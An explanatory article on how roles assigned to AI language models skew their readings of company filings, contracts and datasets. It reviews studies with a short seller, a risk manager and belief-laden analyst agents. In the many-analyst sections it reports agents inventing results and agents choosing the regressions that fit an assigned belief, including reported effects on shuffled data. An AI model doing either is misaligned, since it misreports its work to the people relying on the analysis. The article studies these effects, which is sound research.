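# Analyst personas in AI systems: how an assigned role skews analysis and whether several personas give independent views

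## What is an analytical persona, and when does it skew an analysis?

An analytical persona is a role, viewpoint or temperament that someone assigns to an AI language model before asking it to analyse evidence or give advice. It may be a profession (short seller, general counsel, risk manager), an attitude such as scepticism, or a particular person, often the head of a company. People use personas to analyse contracts, accounts, business plans and takeover proposals, hoping for a more expert or more critical answer than the model gives by default. But the persona can also change what the model concludes from the evidence, and the reader usually sees only one version of the answer.

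### How a persona reaches the model

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It answers a prompt by extending it piece by piece. At each step it usually picks among several likely continuations partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The role description and the annual report under review are both text in the same input, so both can influence every word of the reply.

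Most commercial systems divide that input into a system prompt and user messages. The software company Anaconda advises developers to put constant behaviour, including the role, in the system prompt and to keep user messages for single requests. *Prompting best practices*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a one-line example in which the system prompt gives the model the role of a coding assistant specialising in Python, and the user asks how to sort a list. Users often cannot see the system prompt, so they may not know that the model has been given a role.

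A persona can also be placed in the user's message. Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *The Analyst in the Prompt*, tested models on the reports that US companies file with their regulator, and put the role in a labelled line above each document. Their short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls) is "skeptical of management narratives" and is told to probe for accounting concerns, hidden liabilities and downside risk. Their long-only investor, who buys shares and does not bet against them, should "lean toward identifying upside drivers and durable strengths". The everyday retail investor is described only as a careful reader without specialist training, and is not steered in either direction. So "persona" covers both an identity and a set of directions about what to look for. Most prompts combine the two, so when the conclusion changes, it is hard to tell which one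 caused it.

All of these are assistant roles, meaning that the prompt presents the outlook as the model's own identity. The same outlook can instead go into a user profile, which describes the person the model serves. Asaad and colleagues wrote a matching user profile for the short seller, in which the model remains a neutral analyst and a separate line describes a user who "weighs covenants, leverage, and adverse disclosures heavily" (covenants are conditions that lenders attach to a loan).

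An agent is a language model that other software runs over several steps so that it can fetch documents, use tools and exchange messages with other agents. Several agents can run on the same model and differ only in their role descriptions.

That makes three arrangements possible. The simplest is a single analyst with a role, where one model takes on one persona and gives one answer. In a persona panel, several personas, usually on one model, look at the same question, and the user compares their answers or takes an average or a vote. The panel may also have a chair, an agent that reads what the other personas have written and makes the final decision. A panel's value depends on whether its members make the same errors. If one member guesses too high and another too low, their average will be closer to the truth than a typical member's guess, but if they all guess too high, the average will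 be too high as well. Errors that members tend to make together are called correlated errors, and they are an obvious concern when personas share a model.

### Personas in boardrooms and companies

Company directors have taken to using a single analyst persona in particular. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), an article in the business magazine Fortune, describes a chief executive who has an AI play an activist investor, a shareholder who buys a stake in order to force changes, to get a dissenting view. A director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks the AI to argue against every deal. Others build digital replicas of their colleagues to rehearse difficult meetings. Clients of Diligent, a firm that makes software for boards, have asked it for "a Middle East expert, a sustainability expert, a futurist".

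These are anecdotes, and several come from the head of Diligent, who has a commercial interest. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that for now boards mostly use AI to summarise papers and tidy minutes, neither of which needs a persona. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, writes that nearly half of public companies have yet to formally enable AI in board work. The practice is real but probably still uncommon, at least officially.

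Some AI personas now imitate real executives. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes how Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the financial technology company Circle, used Claude to build an agent that writes and reasons like him. He gave it his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, then opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can try ideas on it before bringing them to him. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in an interview covered by HRD's *Uber staff are using an AI clone of their CEO* that some teams had built a "Dara AI" to rehearse their presentations to him. Slashdot's *Uber Employees Have Built an AI Clone of Their CEO* adds that the bot helps them adjust their slides and improve their delivery.

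A double of this kind is an analytical persona with a very long description. When an employee uses it to rehearse, it should raise the objections the real executive would raise, including the mistaken ones. But copying the executive's blind spots won't help the employee find out whether the plan is any good.

Panels of personas are also in use. Students in an online Harvard Business School boot camp that opened in April 2026 can add AI versions of several professors to one group chat and ask for advice on their start-up ideas, according to The Straits Times.

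People say they assign personas mostly for expertise, focus and a challenge to their own view. The first two reasons have long been part of standard advice. In an earlier guide for developers, Anthropic called assigning a role the most powerful use of the system prompt and claimed that it could "significantly boost" performance in legal analysis or financial modelling, suit the tone to the task and keep the model on topic. In its current guide, the company says only that a role focuses the model's "behavior and tone". Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* (2025) describes heavy role prompting as often unnecessary with modern models and suggests naming the perspective instead. For example, a prompt can request a portfolio analysis that focuses on risk tolerance and long-term growth, without telling the model to act as a financial adviser.

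The reason for wanting a challenge is more social. Somebody should argue against the deal, but few directors enjoy doing that to a colleague's face. The head of Diligent told Birchall that the board can avoid "awkward" arguments if the AI plays devil's advocate.

### One contract, two answers

Two sample answers in Anthropic's earlier guide illustrate both the attraction and the problem of assigning a role. A user asks for the risks in a software licensing agreement, with attention to indemnification, liability and ownership of intellectual property. Without a role, the sample answer describes the clauses as typical and the agreement as standard. When the prompt makes the model general counsel of a Fortune 500 technology company, the answer ends with advice not to sign.

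A role is supposed to produce much of that difference. Both answers include the contract's $500 cap on damages, but only the general counsel's adds that a serious failure could cost millions. However, the two answers also disagree about what section 12 says. In the plain answer, the customer keeps ownership of its modifications to the software, while in the general counsel's, the vendor gains joint ownership of them. These are sample answers from a manual, not experimental results, and the second prompt also mentions that the software is for core data infrastructure, so the role is not the only thing that differs. Still, a lawyer should find the same ownership terms in section 12 whether they want to be thorough or quick.

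### Skew and noise

The neutral baseline is the same model given the same task and evidence but no persona. Persona skew is a systematic shift in the model's conclusions from that baseline, caused by the persona rather than the evidence. The shift must be systematic because a model's answers also vary by chance.

That second kind of variation is noise, which is scatter among repeated judgements of the same case when they ought to agree. People's judgements are noisy too. Patient Safety Learning's *Noise*, a summary of a 2016 Harvard Business Review article, lists mood and the weather among the irrelevant factors that change a person's decisions from one occasion to the next. The blogger Collins relays the same article's comparison with bathroom scales: a scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy is biased, and one that gives a different reading each time you step on it is noisy.

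Suppose a model reads one company report and scores the company's outlook from 0 (very poor) to 100 (excellent), five times with no persona and five times as a short seller. Suppose also that the baseline, from many earlier runs without a persona, is 60.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 48 | 71 | 60 | 66 | 55 | 60 |
| Short seller | 44 | 46 | 45 | 47 | 43 | 45 |

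The scores in the top row are noisy. Any one of them may miss the baseline by as much as 12 points, but the misses go both ways and the average comes out at 60. The short seller's scores hardly scatter at all, and every one of them is low. The average squared distance from 60 splits neatly into the two parts:

average squared distance = (shift of the average)² + variance of the scores

For the top row this gives 0 + 65 = 65, all of it noise. For the short seller it gives 15² + 2 = 227, nearly all of it skew. Averaging five independent runs cuts the variance from noise to about a fifth of a single run's, but it doesn't reduce the short seller's 15-point skew.

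A user who consults only the short seller, five times, will get 43 to 47 and may take the agreement for a sign of reliability. Repeating the same persona cannot reveal the skew; the user also needs a run without the persona. One run of each is not enough. Comparing the 48 in the top row with the short seller's 47 would show almost no skew, while comparing the 71 with the 43 would show nearly twice the actual skew. Measuring the skew takes several runs with the persona and several without, or settings that suppress the random choice of words, which Asaad and colleagues used.

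### Advice may change, the reading should not

Some differences between the answers a model gives two users are legitimate adaptation. For example, a retired saver who cannot afford a loss and a young investor with a secure salary might ask the same model whether to buy shares in a company whose revenue has grown by a fifth but which must repay a large loan within two years. The model could give them opposite advice, and both answers could be good. But the growth, the loan and what they imply for the company's prospects do not depend on who is asking. If the model also gives the saver a gloomier account of those prospects, it counts the saver's caution twice, first when it interprets the evidence and again when it gives advice.

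Asaad and colleagues built this distinction into their test by asking for two scores on every filing, each between −1 and +1. The evidence score should give a neutral analyst's reading of the passages and, according to the instructions, "must not depend on the user". The personalised score may take the user's situation into account, so it is expected to change. Only a change in the evidence score counts as a failure.

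Outside such a test, skew is harder to identify, because many personas change the question as well as the viewpoint. A credit analyst wants to know whether the company will repay its loan, while a momentum trader wants to know whether the recent trend will continue. They can give different answers about the same report without either being skewed. The director who has an AI argue against every deal gets an advocate's brief, and nobody should object to its being one-sided by design. But an AI told to oppose every deal will oppose the good ones too, so its opposition to any one deal carries no information. Only its specific arguments are informative, and only after someone has checked them. A reader who thinks of AI as impartial can easily mistake the brief for a verdict. A persona can deliberately add bias, although McEnteggart told Birchall that AI "removes emotion, stress, and bias".

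A persona can influence more choices when the evidence is a dataset rather than a document. The analyst has to choose which variables to use, which cases to exclude, what to control for and which statistical model to fit. Together, these choices make up the analysis path from the raw data to the result. Two analysts can calculate correctly and still reach different results because they took different paths, so the choices may be skewed even when every figure in the final report is accurate.

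### A shift does not show which answer is wrong

In the invented example, the short seller's score was 15 points below the baseline. That makes it 15 points too low only if the baseline is right. If the company was in trouble, and an informed judge with hindsight would have given it 47, then the short seller was nearly correct and the model without a persona scored the company much too high. Asaad and colleagues say explicitly that their neutral condition is a point of reference, and they don't claim that it gives the true answer. The neutral condition also has some framing of its own. Its prompt begins "You are a careful financial analyst", which is itself a mild role, and even a model with no instructions has tendencies from its training.

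When a change of persona changes the conclusion but the evidence stays the same, something other than the evidence has influenced at least one of the two conclusions. Finding out which one requires an outside check. This is easy for the licensing agreement, because you can look up who owns the modifications in section 12 of the contract. For a company's prospects, it may take a year or more to find out, and many of the judgements that boards ask about, such as whether a rejected deal would have succeeded, can never be checked.

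## Does a model read the same document differently in different roles?

A role can change which passages of a long document a model reads and what it concludes from them. Asaad and colleagues designed their study of company filings to measure these two effects separately, and found that the effect on conclusions is usually larger.

They used 3,575 annual and quarterly reports that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, filed between 2013 and 2024. Twelve models scored every report with the neutral prompt and in nine investor roles. Three of the roles were the short seller, the long-only investor and the everyday retail investor. The other six were a risk manager, a credit analyst, a momentum trader, a value investor (who looks for cheap shares in sound companies), a sell-side analyst (who writes about shares for a broker's clients) and an ESG investor (who has to consider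 environmental, social and governance issues). The results below are for the evidence score, which runs from −1 to +1.

### Which passages the model reads

Annual reports are long, so software often passes the model only the parts that look relevant, a step called retrieval. Asaad and colleagues kept three sections of each filing (management's discussion of the results, the risk factors, and the disclosures about market risk) and cut them into overlapping passages of about 400 tokens, which are words or parts of words. A separate program turned each passage and a search request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returned the eight passages that best matched the request.

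In one version of the experiment, the search request depended on the role, so each persona retrieved its own passages. The short seller drew 20.9% of its passages from the risk factors and the risk manager 22.3%, compared with 13.9% for the neutral analyst. If the short seller gave a more negative score, it might therefore be only because it had read more negative passages.

In the other version, the software searched each filing once, with a neutral request, and gave the same eight passages to every persona. Any difference between the personas' scores then has to come from how the model interpreted those passages.

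### Separating selection from interpretation

To estimate the effect of each role, Asaad and colleagues fitted a regression for each model:

score = level of the filing + shift for the role + remainder

The level of the filing absorbs whatever makes one company's report better or worse than another's. Since every role scored every filing, the shift for the short seller is simply the average difference between its score and the neutral analyst's score on the same filing. They estimated the shifts once with each persona's own passages and once with identical passages, and compared them:

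share that survives = size of shift with identical passages ÷ size of shift with own passages

The formula ignores plus and minus signs because some roles raise the score and others lower it. Here is an example with three invented filings:

| | Neutral analyst | Short seller, own passages | Short seller, identical passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing A | +0.40 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Filing B | +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
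| Filing C | −0.20 | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Average shift | | −0.30 | −0.20 |

Of this short seller's 0.30 skew, 0.20 (67%) came from reading the same passages differently, and the remaining third came from reading different passages.

### What the twelve models did

The real figures were close to the invented ones. Asaad and colleagues' main results average four roles: the short seller, the risk manager, the long-only investor and the ESG investor. When each role was given its own passages, the evidence score shifted by 0.20 on average. When the roles were given identical passages, 69% of that shift remained. The remaining share was between 44% and 89% in every model. For the short seller alone, the median across models was 89%.

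Models differed much more in the size of the shift, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.40, and larger models did not reliably shift less. Meta's Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had the largest average shift, 0.40, compared with 0.25 for the 70-billion-parameter version. But of OpenAI's two open models, the larger one shifted more, averaging 0.30 compared with 0.14 for the smaller.

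The four headline roles were among those with the strongest effects, so 0.20 is too high for a typical role. Asaad and colleagues publish the shift for every model and role, and averaging those figures across the twelve models gives a fuller picture:

| Role | Average size of shift, own passages | Average size of shift, identical passages |
|---|---|---|
| Risk manager | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Short seller | 0.30 | 0.27 |
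| Credit analyst | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Long-only investor | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| ESG investor | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Sell-side analyst | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Value investor | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Retail investor | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Momentum trader | 0.03 | 0.05 |

When each role uses its own passages, the average shift over all nine roles is about 0.12. The two largest shifts belong to the roles instructed to look for trouble, and they hardly shrink when the passages are fixed. The shifts for the long-only investor and the credit analyst shrink by nearly half, so the choice of passages matters much more for them than one would expect from the 69%. The retail investor's description names an identity without suggesting what to find, and this role barely moves the score. The directions in a role description may therefore affect the score more than the job title does, although the study did not vary the two separately.

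The shifts were mostly in the expected direction. All twelve models scored filings higher as a long-only investor when they retrieved their own passages, and eleven scored them lower as a short seller. Two small models from Google's Gemma family were exceptions, giving higher scores as a risk manager. A larger Gemma model had the smallest headline shift, 0.02, but its scores rose by 0.30 when it acted as a credit analyst, a role the headline average excludes. The headline figure would therefore mislead someone looking for a steady model to assess loans.

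The credit analyst role raised the score in eleven of the twelve models. This may be because most companies in the S&P 500 can repay their debts, even those that would make poor investments. If so, the models were partly judging whether a company could repay its debts instead of answering the neutral question in their instructions.

The models reported confidence of around 0.7 to 0.8 out of 1 whatever the role, so their confidence scores don't reveal any of this.

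On DeepSeek-V3.1, the only model for which Asaad and colleagues report a comparison by company size, part of the shift was two to four times larger for companies worth less than $10 billion than for those worth over $50 billion. This was the part that remained when the model read identical passages, even after the outlook was moved from the assistant's role to a user profile. Asaad and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on the prompt when a filing is less standardised or the company is less familiar.

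### How the stated reasons change

The models also had to explain their scores, and the explanations changed with the role. DeepSeek-V3.1, acting as a short seller, read the chipmaker AMD's report for the first quarter of 2021. With the passages it had retrieved itself, it wrote about restrictive debt and a possible write-down after AMD's merger with Xilinx. With the neutral passages, it led with a 93% rise in revenue to $3.4 billion, and its evidence score differed by 0.50. The role was the same both times, so this example illustrates the effect of which passages were selected.

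Coca-Cola's quarterly report of October 2023 also illustrates interpretation. The company had $15.4 billion in cash and similar assets, but it was fighting the US tax authority over a liability that it estimated at $5.6 billion for 2007 to 2009. When each role did its own search, the passage about the cash ranked second for the long-only investor but ninth for the short seller, just outside the eight passages that the model read. The two evidence scores differed by 1.20.

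Then both roles read the same eight passages, including those on the cash and the tax dispute. The long-only investor scored the evidence at +0.20 and recommended buying, calling the dispute "a known risk but manageable". The short seller scored it at −0.30 and recommended selling, describing the tax risks as "major red flags". The two roles could make different recommendations, but they should have given the evidence the same score.

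Selection accounts for slightly more of the disagreement on this filing than interpretation does. Asaad and colleagues write that interpretation accounts for the larger part, but by their own figures it accounts for 0.50 of the 1.20 gap, or 42%. They picked this filing because it had the largest gap between these two roles in the sample, so the averages are better evidence.

Comparing the texts suggests that the selection of passages and their interpretation affect different parts of the answer. On DeepSeek-V3.1, Asaad and colleagues measured how similar each persona's explanation of a filing was to the neutral analyst's, on a scale where 1 means the same direction of meaning. The median rose from 0.72 when each persona had its own passages to 0.81 when all had the same ones. With the passages fixed, the personas discussed much the same facts, but much of their disagreement about the significance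 of those facts remained.

### How far the result can be trusted

The study has no ground truth for a company's outlook, so the neutral scores may be wrong. But if the neutral analyst is too optimistic about a filing and the other roles share that error, it doesn't change the measured shift between roles on that filing.

The models may also have seen the filings, or news about the companies, during training. A model playing a short seller might then recognise a company and draw on a remembered scandal instead of the passages. Asaad and colleagues tested this by hiding the companies' names, and at least 97% of the role effect remained. Memory of a named company is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a model may still recognise a company from its products. They also repeated the comparison with up to 32 passages instead of eight, and 87% to 98% of the shift remained when the roles read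 identical passages. These extra checks covered only two of the twelve models.

The study tested twelve models, all of which anyone can download, so it does not cover closed commercial models such as Claude. Newer models may also behave differently.

In small checks outside finance, assigned roles shifted a model's judgments of medical studies more than its judgments of court opinions or policy reports. Asaad and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.1 200 sets of medical studies, 200 court opinions and 500 government policy reports, and assigned roles that suited each subject. The model judged whether the evidence supported the document's own conclusion. By construction it did, so any movement away from that answer was an error. In medicine, a clinician, a health-care payer and a patient advocate each moved the evidence score by 0.10 to 0.14, close to the shifts from financial roles on the same model.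 The typical shift was only 0.01 for court opinions and 0.02 for policy reports. Asaad and colleagues attribute the difference to a company's outlook leaving more room for interpretation than a court's reasoning in support of its own ruling. That is plausible, but four tasks on one model are not enough to establish it.

The scores still carried some information about the companies. For each role, Asaad and colleagues ranked about 3,400 filings by evidence score and tracked the companies' share prices against the S&P 500 for a year. In eight of the nine roles, companies in the top fifth did clearly better than those in the bottom fifth. The average difference across all roles and models was about 3 percentage points, but for the risk manager it was close to zero. On DeepSeek-V3.1, however, the risk manager's scores were linked more strongly than any other role's to how much the share price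 fluctuated over the following month, which is arguably what a risk manager should notice.

A role can lower every score without changing the order much. In the invented example, the short seller marked down all three filings, but A still came first and C last. An investor who buys the ten highest-ranked companies might hardly notice this skew, but one who buys every company that scores above zero would buy A and B on the neutral scores and only A on the short seller's.

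The link with returns also calls for some caution, because a model trained after 2024 may have learned which companies did well. Comparing roles on the same filing cannot remove that advantage from a ranking of different companies. The hidden-name test does not rule out this problem, because it measured only the role effect.

### Studies with a known answer

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Same Claim, Different Judgment*, avoided the problem of missing ground truth by using claims that fact-checkers had already labelled true or false. They asked 22 models to judge 144 financial claims, first without a scenario and then within an investor scenario that combined a role (retail investor, professional investor or company owner) with one of five well-known habits, such as overconfidence or herding (following the crowd).

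The models were good at identifying false claims, with or without a scenario. They were worse at identifying true claims, and the scenarios mostly made them reject more of these. The scenarios involving retail investors and herding had the largest effects. So a role can move a judgement away from a known correct answer, which the filings study could not show for company outlooks. However, only 23 of the 144 claims were true, so a few changed answers can noticeably change the results. The test also depends more on a model's prior knowledge, because the claims came without a document to read.

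Liu and colleagues found that larger models' answers varied less across roles, whereas Asaad and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size. The tasks may explain the difference. A larger model is more likely to know whether a widely reported claim is true, so the role has less influence on its answer. Whether Coca-Cola's cash outweighs its tax dispute is a matter of judgment, with no established answer for a larger model to know.

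### When the difference is intended

Some researchers want their personas to disagree. *GuruAgents* (2025) describes agents that imitate famous investors, including Benjamin Graham and Warren Buffett, and score companies with different weights for each investor. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), three models answered a questionnaire about their appetite for risk, and their answers followed the risk level the prompt assigned, as a financial adviser would want.

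Researchers have also used disagreement among personas to estimate how much real investors disagree. Oh (2026), in *Discussion of Bhagwat, Cookson, Dim, and Niessner (2026)*, reviews a study in which a model read company news as 216 investors who differed in income, politics and other characteristics. When the personas disagreed more, trading in the company's shares was unusually heavy on the same day and the next. Oh is not convinced that the model reproduces how such people think, since it may rely on stereotypes. Oh also recommends asking each persona for its forecast separately from its decision to buy or sell, so that differences in belief aren't confused with differences in appetite for risk.

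In an investment experiment, *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* found that irrelevant cues changed the models' recommendations while their probability estimates stayed close to correct. In the filings study, by contrast, the reading of the evidence shifted. A user who sees only the recommendation cannot tell which of these failures occurred.

### The model without a persona also leans

Models have investment preferences even when the prompt assigns no investor role. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that seven models consistently favoured particular investments, such as Apple shares. To test for such preferences, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave six models equally strong invented arguments for buying and selling each of 427 well-known stocks, and asked for a decision ten times per stock. A model that weighed only the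 arguments would have no reason to keep choosing the same side.

Several models kept choosing the same side, particularly for large companies. Lee and colleagues' score measures how consistently a model decides, and always selling counts as much as always buying. It therefore shows that some models decide more consistently about large companies, not that they prefer them, as the paper claims. On DeepSeek-V3, the score fell from 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies to 0.67 for the smallest. This fits the filings study, where the role influenced a closely related model more when the company was smaller. But if familiarity with the company were what mainly limited the role's influence, hiding the names should have made the effect noticeably stronger, and it hardly changed.

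In Lee and colleagues' test of investment styles, all six models favoured contrarian arguments, which expect a fallen share to recover, over arguments that a trend will continue. The difference was statistically significant in four of them. Most models reversed their decision less than 60% of the time even when the predicted price change was 15% in the arguments against their preferred style and only 5% in those for it. Lee and colleagues note that a model trained to reason step by step might simply compare the numbers, so this result may not apply to newer systems.

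*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) found an even plainer tendency to recommend buying in a live record of daily recommendations for 24 large US stocks, mostly in technology. When Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all gave a buy or sell recommendation for the same stock, all three recommended buying 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after the market had fallen. Those figures exclude days when any of the models gave neither recommendation, and DeepSeek on its own recommended selling fairly often. The majority recommendation was right 59.9% of the time. Because the models are this optimistic by default, the lower scores they give as a short seller could sometimes be an improvement.

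But a more professional role does not necessarily remove the optimism. Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, compared AI and human replies to the same posts on an investment forum. They had a model estimate the chance that the share price would rise, before and after reading each reply. The average human reply lowered the estimate by 0.23, and the average AI reply raised it by 0.03. Telling the AI to answer as a professional investor closed only about 14% of that gap. They used Mistral-7B, a small, old model, and the people on that forum may be unusually sceptical. The professional investor role also did not ask for scepticism, as a short seller role would.

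A neutral prompt does not stop a model from being swayed by opinions in the document itself. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that models moved towards human analysts' ratings when those ratings appeared in the reports they read, even when the ratings were fake.

Even without a persona, models do not share a single neutral reading of a document. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models the same instructions and the same 1,946 transcripts of calls between company managers and analysts. They compared how the models ranked the calls on thirteen measures, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment, the measure closest to a company's outlook, but only 0.32 for integrity. Two people who both leave out the persona can therefore get quite different answers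 about management's integrity just because they use different models.

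## Can a persona change the result of a statistical analysis?

A persona can change a statistical result without causing calculation errors, by influencing the choices made during the analysis. Many-analyst studies, which give the same dataset to many human teams, have shown how much these choices matter.

### Twenty-nine teams, one dataset

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Every team received the same records of 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and of the 3,147 referees those players had met in their careers. Two people who did not know the research question had graded the players' skin tone from photographs.

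Twenty teams found a statistically significant link, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, and nine did not. No team found a significant link in the opposite direction. Silberzahn and colleagues compared the sizes of the estimates using odds ratios, which divide the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players by the odds for the lightest-skinned. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The highest estimate came from one of the nine teams without a significant result. Its margin of error ran from 0.11 to 78.66, a range that includes no difference and large differences in either direction.

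The teams differed in ordinary decisions. They used 21 combinations of control variables. Of the 15 teams that fitted a logistic model, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes, 11 found a significant link, compared with three of the six that fitted a linear one. Players and referees meet repeatedly, so the observations are not independent, and the teams handled this differently. Of the 15 teams that estimated separate terms for players, referees or both, 12 found a significant link, compared with four of the eight that only adjusted their margins of error for the repetition.

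An analyst who faces four decisions like these, with three reasonable options each, can take 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 analysis paths. With seven decisions, there are 2,187. Most analysts report one or a few of these paths.

One disagreement among the teams shows why an expert reviewer can't simply rule out the wrong analyses. Ten teams had controlled for a player's club or league, which could help account for some clubs playing more roughly than others. But the dataset recorded only the player's club at the time of data collection, while the red cards covered whole careers. One team leader's reanalysis suggested that these controls might explain why some teams had found no significant result. After a long email debate, the organisers let each team decide whether to keep the controls.

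The analysts' prior beliefs about the answer did not explain much of the variation, and neither did their expertise or the ratings they gave each other's methods. In this case, the spread looks more like noise than skew.

### Researchers with strong views

Analysts are more likely to care about the answer when the subject is immigration. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 71 teams used the same international survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers on these teams had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

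The teams produced 1,253 estimates. On average, pro-immigration teams found a slightly positive effect on support (0.014) and anti-immigration teams a slightly negative one (−0.019). The gap grew from 0.033 to 0.085 when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, experience and team size. Combinations of five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Teams at both extremes scored lower than moderate teams in a blind review of their methods.

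An earlier analysis of the same experiment had found that the researchers' characteristics explained very little. Borjas and Breznau object that it held the design decisions constant, which removed the route by which ideology affects the result. Their argument is sound in principle, but the evidence is disputed. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) argue in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* that a coding error excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer significant once they correct it. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that there was no such error and that their conclusions stand.

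Even without this dispute, a study of human teams could only show a correlation, because nobody can randomly assign political views to sociologists. With AI agents, random assignment is easy, and each analysis costs a dollar or two.

### Five personas and nearly 5,000 analyses

AI analysts disagree with each other even without a persona. Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large US index fund. The agents ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets its models write and run code. They often chose different measures for the same thing, such as the number of shares traded or their dollar value. Two versions of Claude also each had their own stable preferences, which Gao and Xiao call "empirical styles". Any effect of a persona has to be measured against this existing variation.

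Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, did this with three datasets: the red-card data, an experiment on whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and a long-running US election survey. They used the survey to ask whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions that match their ideology more closely. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, so that agents could not disagree merely because they had answered different questions, and let the agents decide everything else. The agents ran on four models, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

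One of the five personas was neutral. The prompt presented the hypothesis as plausible to a second and as implausible to a third. The other two had to find support for the hypothesis, one of them under much heavier pressure.

Another AI agent read the complete record of each of the 4,946 runs and rejected those that invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or had other serious faults. 
Of all the runs, 67% passed. Even among these, the conclusions varied widely. On the election survey, some showed a positive effect and others a negative one.

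The share of runs that judged the hypothesis supported rose steadily from the sceptical persona to the one under the most pressure to confirm it. The difference between these two was 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. The instruction to seek confirmation accounted for most of this gap. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, and on the red-card and programming questions the p-values (which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no effect) hardly differed from the neutral persona's.

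That fits the company filings, where the roles with the largest shifts were the ones Asaad and colleagues had told to look for trouble. It also agrees with the human red-card study, in which prior beliefs explained little. If this were the only experiment, it would be reasonable to conclude that a persona with an opinion is fairly harmless unless it is told to look for evidence.

### A hundred regressions per agent

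In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about whether or how immigration affects public support for welfare, coffee affects health, social media affects teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. On immigration and coffee, the two personas disagreed about the direction of the effect. On the other two questions, one persona believed in the effect and the other doubted it.

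Miao and colleagues gave all the personas the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously and told none of them to reach a particular result. They ran 20 agents for each persona on each question, 160 in all, using Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten regressions (statistical models that relate an outcome to possible explanations), looked at all the results so far and decided what to try next. At the end it had to choose one of its 100 regressions as its main finding.

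On all four questions, the reported findings leaned towards the assigned belief. On immigration, the average gap between the two personas was 0.020, meaning that for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population, the pro-immigration agents' estimate of the change in support for welfare was two percentage points higher than the anti-immigration agents' estimate. Miao and colleagues put the gap among 42 human teams from the earlier experiment at 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large.

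The 72% is a rough comparison at best. Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by how strongly they believed the hypothesis, which is different from wanting tougher immigration laws. The agents' gap would be only about a quarter as large as Borjas and Breznau's adjusted gap of 0.085. The units are also uncertain. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), which reports a third experiment with the same survey, describes the human estimates as standardised, in which case they are not percentage points. None of this affects the comparison between the two AI personas, which is the part that came from a controlled experiment.

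In a better test, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, so that Sweden in 2006 might get Japan's figure from another year. Any remaining link between immigration and welfare attitudes was due to chance. The two personas still reported opposing results, with a gap of 0.008. The correct result was roughly zero, so at least one persona must have reported an effect that did not exist. The gap was less than half as large as on the real data, which suggests that the agents could push their results further apart when the data contained some real patterns.

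The agents' findings were also much more statistically certain than the human teams'. A z-statistic divides an estimate by its margin of uncertainty, and values above about 2 or below about -2 usually count as significant. The average z-statistics of the two AI personas differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

### How the gap opened: exploration and selection

Miao and colleagues recorded every regression, whereas a published study usually contains only the final analysis, so they could see when the two personas began to diverge. In the first round, the personas hardly differed on any of the four questions. The gap widened from round to round, and again when the agents chose what to report.

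Miao and colleagues call these two routes exploration and selection. Exploration is the growth of the gap between the average regression in round 1 and the average regression in round 10. Selection is the further growth between the round 10 average and the regression that the agent reports. An invented example, in percentage points, shows the arithmetic:

| | Average in round 1 | Average in round 10 | Reported |
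|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration persona | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Anti-immigration persona | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

In this example, exploration contributes 0.8 points and selection 0.5, while 0.2 was there from the start. In the real experiment, exploration and selection both contributed substantially on all four questions.

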